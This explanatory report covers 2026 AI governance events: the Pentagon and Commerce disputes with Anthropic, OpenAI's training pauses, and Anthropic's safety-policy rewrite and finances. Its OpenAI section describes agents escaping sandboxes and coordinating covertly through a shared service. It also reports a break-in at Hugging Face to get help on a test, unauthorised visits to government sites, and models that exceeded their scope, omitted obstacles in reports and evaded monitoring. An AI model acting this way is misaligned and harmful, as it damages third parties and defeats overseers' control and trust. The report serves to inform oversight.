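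Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he said Anthropic knows how its models fail and can decline to sell them for tasks they cannot do safely. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, warned the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

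The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and to learn a supplier's limits before building its model into a weapon. It does not justify making a contractor with no military use for Claude give it up. Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. An engineer can test whether a model identifies targets reliably, but legislators and courts normally decide how closely a government may watch its citizens.

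It has also become harder to tell what the two sides disagree about. On CNBC, Michael complained that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's order. According to the order, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 that month. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, but Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in response.

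The department relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. During those 18 days, Anthropic in effect needed the government's consent to sell its own product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

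Anthropic made several changes to get it back. It added classifiers, filters that detect and block harmful requests, to stop people from using the models for cyberattacks. While Anthropic refined the classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, had to handle some routine coding tasks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that Anthropic promised to give the government access to models before release and to share what it learned about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, complained about "the government picking the customers".

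The Commerce Department therefore got Anthropic to be more cautious in under three weeks, while the Pentagon tried for months to make it less cautious and failed. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's proposed terms because the Pentagon was a customer, but defying the Commerce Department's legal prohibition would have exposed the company to penalties.

Going to court would have helped Anthropic less in June than in March. Even if a judge had acted as fast as Lin did in March, the company would have waited 17 days, almost as long as the controls lasted. A government can therefore stop a release before a court reviews whether its order is lawful. The Pentagon's closest equivalent for forcing a supplier to remove its limits was the Defense Production Act, which it threatened to use but never did.

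## OpenAI's training pauses and withheld model in 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in 2026 and withheld one model it had planned to release. No government is known to have ordered these steps, whereas Commerce Department officials forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. OpenAI acted only after its AI agents had broken into another company, and it had let similar behaviour continue for weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew.

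### From the first signals to the break-in

An AI agent is a model that can work through a long task on its own using software tools. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

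An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the company's security response in July did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. On 5 July staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

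By the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for help with a test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

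Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to a timeline relayed by Dubach, a blogger. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI's staff back to their own agents. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI publicly admitted its part the next day.

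### What went wrong with the warnings

OpenAI therefore had evidence of the behaviour for almost eight weeks before it connected its agents with the attack. More monitoring would have helped, because OpenAI was not running its best monitors on these evaluations. But it did receive several warnings, and each failed for a different reason.

In May the information stayed with a team that either did not see its importance or did not get it to people who could act. In June it reached staff who could recommend a stop, and they recommended against one. By 5 July some of what the on-call staff had learned eight days earlier had apparently been lost, because the leaders dealing with the crash did not know about the message board. They treated the problem as a software flaw and fixed it, which wiped the board, and then let the same kind of agents carry on.

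OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about these events on 26 August. In the report, it acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI staff are now expected to pause the activity after a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless someone had a reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but the post does not name those people.

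### The summer shutdowns

OpenAI first stopped the evaluation and cut its research systems' access to the internet. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of models that did most of the damage, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and of models derived from it. That model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so the company lost no product by stopping it, and its services to customers continued throughout.

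The larger halt became public on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety.

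On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggers a halt under its own framework. It slowed work on the model and told the White House, and a White House official described this as voluntary (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

OpenAI's explanations of the August pause do not quite match. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, told a briefing the same day that "everything that we're doing" was meant to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, which cites CNN. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to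 strengthen its training systems.

The August announcement gives no start date for the two-week pause but describes it as already over, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra on the 7th. The break-in is therefore the more likely cause, although early test results for Astra may already have worried staff. The finding may help explain why the largest run stayed on hold longer.

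It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI published the announcement under the company's name. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, defended the pause to reporters and said that laboratories and countries needed tools to coordinate their pace, but he is not on record as having ordered it.

The cost is uncertain too. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes the value of the delayed training. A spokesperson said Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", at first because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and then because OpenAI took extra time on safety (Fortune (2026)).

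### Eleven days in September

OpenAI released Astra in September. The same month, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and on September 20 OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

News reports at the time also linked the pause to OpenAI's admission, made shortly before, that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting US government websites without authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* names the sites as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau and says the information there was public. OpenAI's later account mentions only the configuration error as the trigger. The company could have had both in mind, since it was reviewing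 months of its agents' activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its services, some of which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It made repairs, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

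OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research had published their findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's systems on 22 October. They may have warned OpenAI privately much earlier, but the findings were published too late for anyone outside the company to use them to argue against the restart.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision first reported by The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it reported its work to users. The model had become less prone to giving up too easily, but Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may do things nobody has allowed.

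Jain is the only person on record explaining the decision, but may not have made it. Beaumont reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision.

The decision left OpenAI without an expected new product on the eve of its annual developer conference, though it still had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. The gap lasted seven weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version of Astra, so OpenAI may well have reused much of the work that went into the withheld model.

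A stricter rule on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for it. This limit on what release rules can prevent may soon matter more. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios investigation of 24 November into unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff described these models as more capable and harder to control than anything on sale, and said that some might never be released. The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but had announced neither as a general policy.

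| Decision | Who explained it | Evidence | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July shutdown | The company | Internal alerts and Hugging Face's records | The research model behind the attack and its derivatives | Products and most other work |
| Pause announced on 18 August | Jakub Pachocki | The break-in and early test results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Smaller runs, evaluations and products |
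| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | The company | A research model's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Products and security testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Saachi Jain | Internal tests of whether it stayed in scope and how it reported its work | The release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

In late November Pachocki called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). By then, OpenAI's own frontier training had been running again for two months.

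### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and restarted training. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

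The researchers called this a pretext. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company verbally gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any confidential technology. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI has said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published details that would let an outsider check either account.

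The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI replied publicly that it agreed with these recommendations.

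Even if OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows how weak safety staff's position is. Korbak had been among the more outspoken employees warning that people were losing the ability to monitor Astra. Such warnings may well have helped persuade OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company could still dismiss him that same week without anyone else's agreement. Wang feared that the remaining employees would conclude that it was dangerous to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

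### Who or what made OpenAI stop

Hugging Face is the most likely to have changed OpenAI's behaviour in July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation because of its own alert on 19 July, when it knew of no connection with the attack. It had also found a serious compromise on 5 July, but had restarted its tests two days later. After it learned that there was a victim, however, it shut down a whole family of models. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had gone further by 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI might have stopped for longer for that reason alone.

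Hugging Face's announcement also made secrecy a poor option for OpenAI. Its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, and the police already had a complaint. OpenAI named itself promptly, one day after making the connection, but it may have had little to gain from waiting.

The outside investigators' report came too late to have caused the summer pause. METR and Redwood Research published the 91-page report on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause and two days before it restarted its largest run. OpenAI had seen some of their analysis earlier, so the investigators may have influenced the conditions for restarting.

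Their report made the incident harder to dismiss as a small accident. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune (2026)). That period excludes the warnings in May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the company's response on 19 July. OpenAI, rather than the investigators, therefore reviewed why its staff had not stopped the agents.

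Safety staff probably had the most influence on the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, since the Associated Press attributes it to researchers' concerns and no known incident involved that model. The safety staff's influence on the training pauses cannot be separated from the executives'. Engineers would have supplied the evidence, executives would normally have approved a halt on this scale, and both could have reached the same view at the same time.

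OpenAI's safety framework may also have constrained it in August, because the company slowed work on Astra when its rule on Critical models seemed likely to apply. But the two-week pause had already begun by then, and it also covered other models, which the rule did not require. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the rule, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

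The board committee has the legal power to delay a release and oversees safety during development, so it could have been responsible for any of these decisions. OpenAI does not credit the committee with any of them in its announcements. The dates are consistent with three possibilities: the committee may have insisted in private, approved what executives proposed, or learned of some decisions afterwards.

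Politicians were pressing OpenAI throughout. When it tightened its controls on Astra in early August, members of Congress were already calling for new laws, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the break-in opened in September, after the August pause but before the September one. Reuters confirmed only on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. By then OpenAI had made all four decisions. But Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so it could have influenced all four decisions if OpenAI knew about it.

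Fear of liability is the cause whose timing is hardest to establish. The break-in raised questions about who would pay for the damage, and OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, assisted by technical experts. Any large company would do so after a security breach, whether or not it expected a lawsuit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he believed there was "no malicious intent", which made a lawsuit from Hugging Face seem less likely. Other organisations that OpenAI's agents had reached might have been more willing to sue.

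### Restraint or exposure

RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) presents GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that a company can restrain itself. RedState is a partisan opinion site, and its writer is wary of regulation that might help China, but the argument deserves an answer. OpenAI tested the model, found a fault and cancelled the launch before the public had access. No outsider is known to have found the fault or demanded the delay.

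The September pause also supports this reading. OpenAI's monitors caught the model within minutes, and the company halted valuable work, a much stronger response than the small breach seemed to require. An executive who cared only about appearances might have fixed the configuration error and said nothing.

The events of June and early July suggest the opposite. OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were evading their limits, nobody outside the company was watching, and the work continued apart from a two-day break. The company became much more cautious after a victim went to the police and journalists began asking questions. By September Altman had publicly backed calls for the industry to slow down, so releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been awkward for him, particularly the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

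Public exposure was probably the deciding factor in July, and OpenAI's own judgement played a larger part by late September. The two are hard to separate, because executives who have just been through a public failure may sincerely come to see the risk differently, though their caution might fade as the incident recedes.

One of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra was the way it reported its work to users. According to OpenAI's published safety assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some of the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI released it two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It may still have been a clear improvement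 on the version OpenAI withheld, but the comparisons Mowshowitz quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the model met OpenAI's standard for release or OpenAI lowered that standard.

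## How rivals, compute contracts and investors press on Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its staff blamed rivals that would not stop and governments that showed little interest in making them stop. Rivals have no vote at Anthropic, and its suppliers and outside investors have very little say, but all three can affect its safety decisions by increasing what it stands to lose by being cautious.

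### The promise and its replacement

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 revision included the same promise.

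In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now among those recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model can already make that case. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are as good. By "highly capable" it means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

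Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on such changes, but the trust can't veto them. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the directors in February, but those already on the board must have agreed to the rewrite.

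The rewrite gave the trust, which can generally act only through directors, one direct power. Both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if a major part of its case for going ahead with a dangerous model is that the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. But the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy oversee the report, so they would probably be the first to judge how big a part that argument plays. The board could also remove this requirement in one of the policy's frequent revisions. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* mentions a revision in August.

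### Why Anthropic's staff wanted the change

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

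Anthropic argued in the policy that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet, so it dropped the promise before having to choose between honoring it and keeping up with rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

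In his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Under the old policy, concluding that the models had such capabilities would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, so the pressure was likely to grow.

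A company that evaluates its own models and loses out when they get a bad result has a reason to be lenient. This is a serious objection to strict self-imposed rules, but less of an objection to the pause. An outside assessor whose income did not depend on the result could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic could keep its promise to stop if it had.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recalls a July 2024 article in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard commitments like this one "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. The promise did fail, but it is less clear whether investors or suppliers were the cause. Anthropic's staff blamed rivals, politics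 and unreliable tests, and none of their accounts mentions an investor or supplier asking for the change.

Anthropic had already dropped a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level before its models reached the third. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without defining the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

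The old policy did change what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with making the models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That work was demanding and needed cooperation from busy people in many departments, but Anthropic could do it and keep releasing models. A long pause would have been a far greater sacrifice, and the company removed the obligation before any model triggered it. A rule that a developer writes for itself can therefore hold staff to a goal their leaders support, but it offers much less protection once the leaders no longer want to make the sacrifices it requires.

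Companies can escape a safety rule without rewriting it, by disputing what it means or covers. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' safety policies, gives two examples. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. xAI had ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anthropic at least published and defended its change, so critics could see which commitments it had dropped.

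### Can one company slow down?

In September 2026 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He and the head of Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Judging by its prospectus, Anthropic was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

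Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The article also quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

The case against slowing down unilaterally combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the company would lose too much business to remain a leading developer. The second, made by Kaplan, is that slowing down would not make anyone safer because rivals would carry on.

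Anthropic's customers seem to notice quickly when a rival has a better model. Revenue grew by about 146% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal demand may also have played a part. Still, 47% is very fast growth for a difficult quarter, so falling somewhat behind does not immediately threaten the company's survival.

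Anthropic also paused some of its own work that year, after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It lost research time but still released the new Opus model in September.

The pause on new general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November is a much better test, because it covers what Anthropic sells. No public law or industry agreement required the pause, so it shows that a leading developer can begin to slow down by itself. It does not yet show whether the developer can continue, because the pause was only days old at the start of December and customers could still buy the existing models. OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits of their own on the same day, so Anthropic may have hoped that it would not be alone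 for long.

The best evidence for Kaplan's claim is Anthropic's own behaviour. Anthropic released its new Opus model two days after OpenAI halted training in September, probably without knowing about the halt. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next release. OpenAI's caution therefore gave Anthropic an advantage, whether or not Anthropic sought one.

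OpenAI's pause still helped, because it gave the company time to find and repair ways for agents to escape, which made its own models less dangerous whatever Anthropic did. The argument that pausing alone is pointless is strongest for dangers that any developer could cause, such as a model that helps people make weapons, and weaker when the danger comes from one company's faulty security.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei made a promise without the conditions in the February policy. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Taken literally, this goes further than the commitment the company withdrew nine months earlier, because it does not depend on having a lead or on what rivals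 do. The release pause 11 days later was consistent with the promise. But even the policy, which needed the board's approval to change, lasted less than three years, and a chief executive's statement is easier to abandon.

### How long Anthropic could afford to stop

According to the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and the operating loss was $567 million. The Tech Portal, which reports these figures, adds that six companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion public offering, with the rest going to existing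 shareholders who sold.

Cash and new money together come to about $237 billion. To estimate how long this would last if Anthropic released nothing new, the sum below makes the following assumptions:

- Anthropic pays the full $69.8 billion due in the first year and buys no other computing.
- Its other running costs stay at their third-quarter level. Total operating costs were about $17.5 billion, of which compute and infrastructure took about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The remaining $7.5 billion a quarter comes to $30 billion a year.
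- It raises no more money, cancels no contracts and received the whole private placement in cash.
- Its cash did not change between the end of September and the start of the halt.

On these assumptions, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in the first year.

| Annual revenue during the halt | Money left after one year | How long it lasts if contract payments stay level | How long it lasts if they double after the first year |
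|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | $205 billion | Over 7 years | About 3 years |
| $34 billion (half that rate) | $171 billion | About 3 years 7 months | About 2 years 3 months |
| Nothing | $137 billion | About 2 years 4 months | About 1 year 10 months |

The bottom row is much harsher than a halt to new releases, because Anthropic would also withdraw every existing model. Even then, the money would last well over a year.

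The payments after the first year are the least certain. About $826 billion would remain, due by 2045. The payments are probably larger in the earlier years, because Anthropic's Google contract ends in 2033 and its Amazon contract in 2036. An even spread would be about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic owes in the first year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says the October filing left the total for these commitments blank, and the figures reported since do not include a yearly schedule.

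The estimate also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) says Anthropic did not count these payments in its $895.4 billion total. Lawsuits, interest on debt, some taxes, and building costs outside the listed commitments could shorten the period further. Other omissions would lengthen it. Operating costs normally include staff shares and depreciation, which use no cash in the period. Anthropic could also earn interest on its reserves, cut staff or end some contracts early.

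A halt would save the company some money too. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear ones. It would have less need for such deals if it had no new model to launch. It could also use idle machines for safety work, which took up only about 6% of its research computing during one week in July, according to company figures reported by Wang and Soni.

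The most doubtful assumption in the top row is that customers would wait. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Most became large customers within the past year, so there is little evidence of how they would react to a long delay.

Running out of cash is therefore unlikely to force Anthropic to end its pause in 2027. Its spending commitments still make a long pause unattractive, because Anthropic made them expecting rapid growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup this spending. If sales stayed flat for two years, Anthropic could pay its bills but would own or rent far more computing capacity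 than its business needed, and its leaders would feel that pressure long before the money ran out.

### Suppliers that also own shares

Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC bought the shares in the private placement. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's cloud providers and competitors, and Anthropic warns investors that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

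Anthropic's compute contracts make a pause expensive even if no supplier threatens Anthropic. If the company spends less than its agreed minimum with Google, it must pay the difference, and similar terms apply at Amazon. It can cancel its $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft materially breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave a smaller total of $518 billion, about 80% of which was payments that Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

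A minimum payment also gives Google less reason to object to a pause, since it is paid whether or not the machines are in use. A short pause may cost Anthropic nothing extra under the Google contract if it can make up the spending before 2033, but it would cost more if Google measures the shortfall every year. It is unclear from press reports which applies.

A supplier would do more damage by delaying capacity. Anthropic expects the supply of computing to be the main limit on AI development, so late chips could hold back both the training of its next model and sales of its existing ones. A delay would slow Anthropic but wouldn't necessarily make it safer, because safety research needs chips too. Long contracts limit suppliers' power. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases, worth about $161.2 billion, unless there is a default, so Broadcom can't withdraw the equipment simply because it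 dislikes a decision to pause.

SpaceXAI has more freedom to withdraw. CNA reports that its agreements with Anthropic can largely be cancelled with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, either side can end one of them, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could therefore stop paying some of its largest bills about three months into a long pause, but SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could also take away computing capacity with the same notice.

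Investors could also refuse to put in new money, but that would matter little while Anthropic has more than $200 billion. Most of its large shareholders also cannot sell quickly, because restrictions on holders of more than 0.5% can last up to a year. A refusal to invest would matter more if a long pause used up the cash and the contract payments rose. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, so replacing shareholders' money with loans might be expensive.

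None of the coverage of the prospectus describes a supplier or investor using these powers to change a safety decision at Anthropic. The US government, not a cloud provider, got Fable 5 taken off the market in June 2026. The closest precedent is Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which concerned who ran the company. Private pressure could easily go unreported, especially when Anthropic's managers can work out what a large shareholder would dislike without being told.

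Public investors can also exert pressure through the share price. When it falls, raising money becomes more expensive and employees' shares lose value. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News). Investors who bought shares were warned of this risk, but they were also told that revenue depends on frequent new models, so many will probably treat a long pause as a departure from the plan.

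### What an insurer could stop

An insurer profits when its customer avoids accidents, so it could in principle push Anthropic towards caution. It can charge more for risky conduct, inspect the company, demand particular safeguards or refuse cover. Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this effect moral hazard, and Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

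Trout argues that whether insurance makes a company more careful depends first on how distorted its incentives are without insurance. A firm may take too little care if a disaster would cost more than it could ever pay, if it is racing rivals for market share or if its founders are overconfident. Whether insurance corrects these distortions depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. For example, insurers sometimes compete by charging too little, or encourage customers to complete checklists instead of reducing danger.

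Trout finds many of these distortions in frontier AI. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals share the benefits, so each company has reason to do too little. An accident at one developer could also damage the reputation of all the others, as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power. Insurance should help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because buyers already punish a company for ordinary faults in its products.

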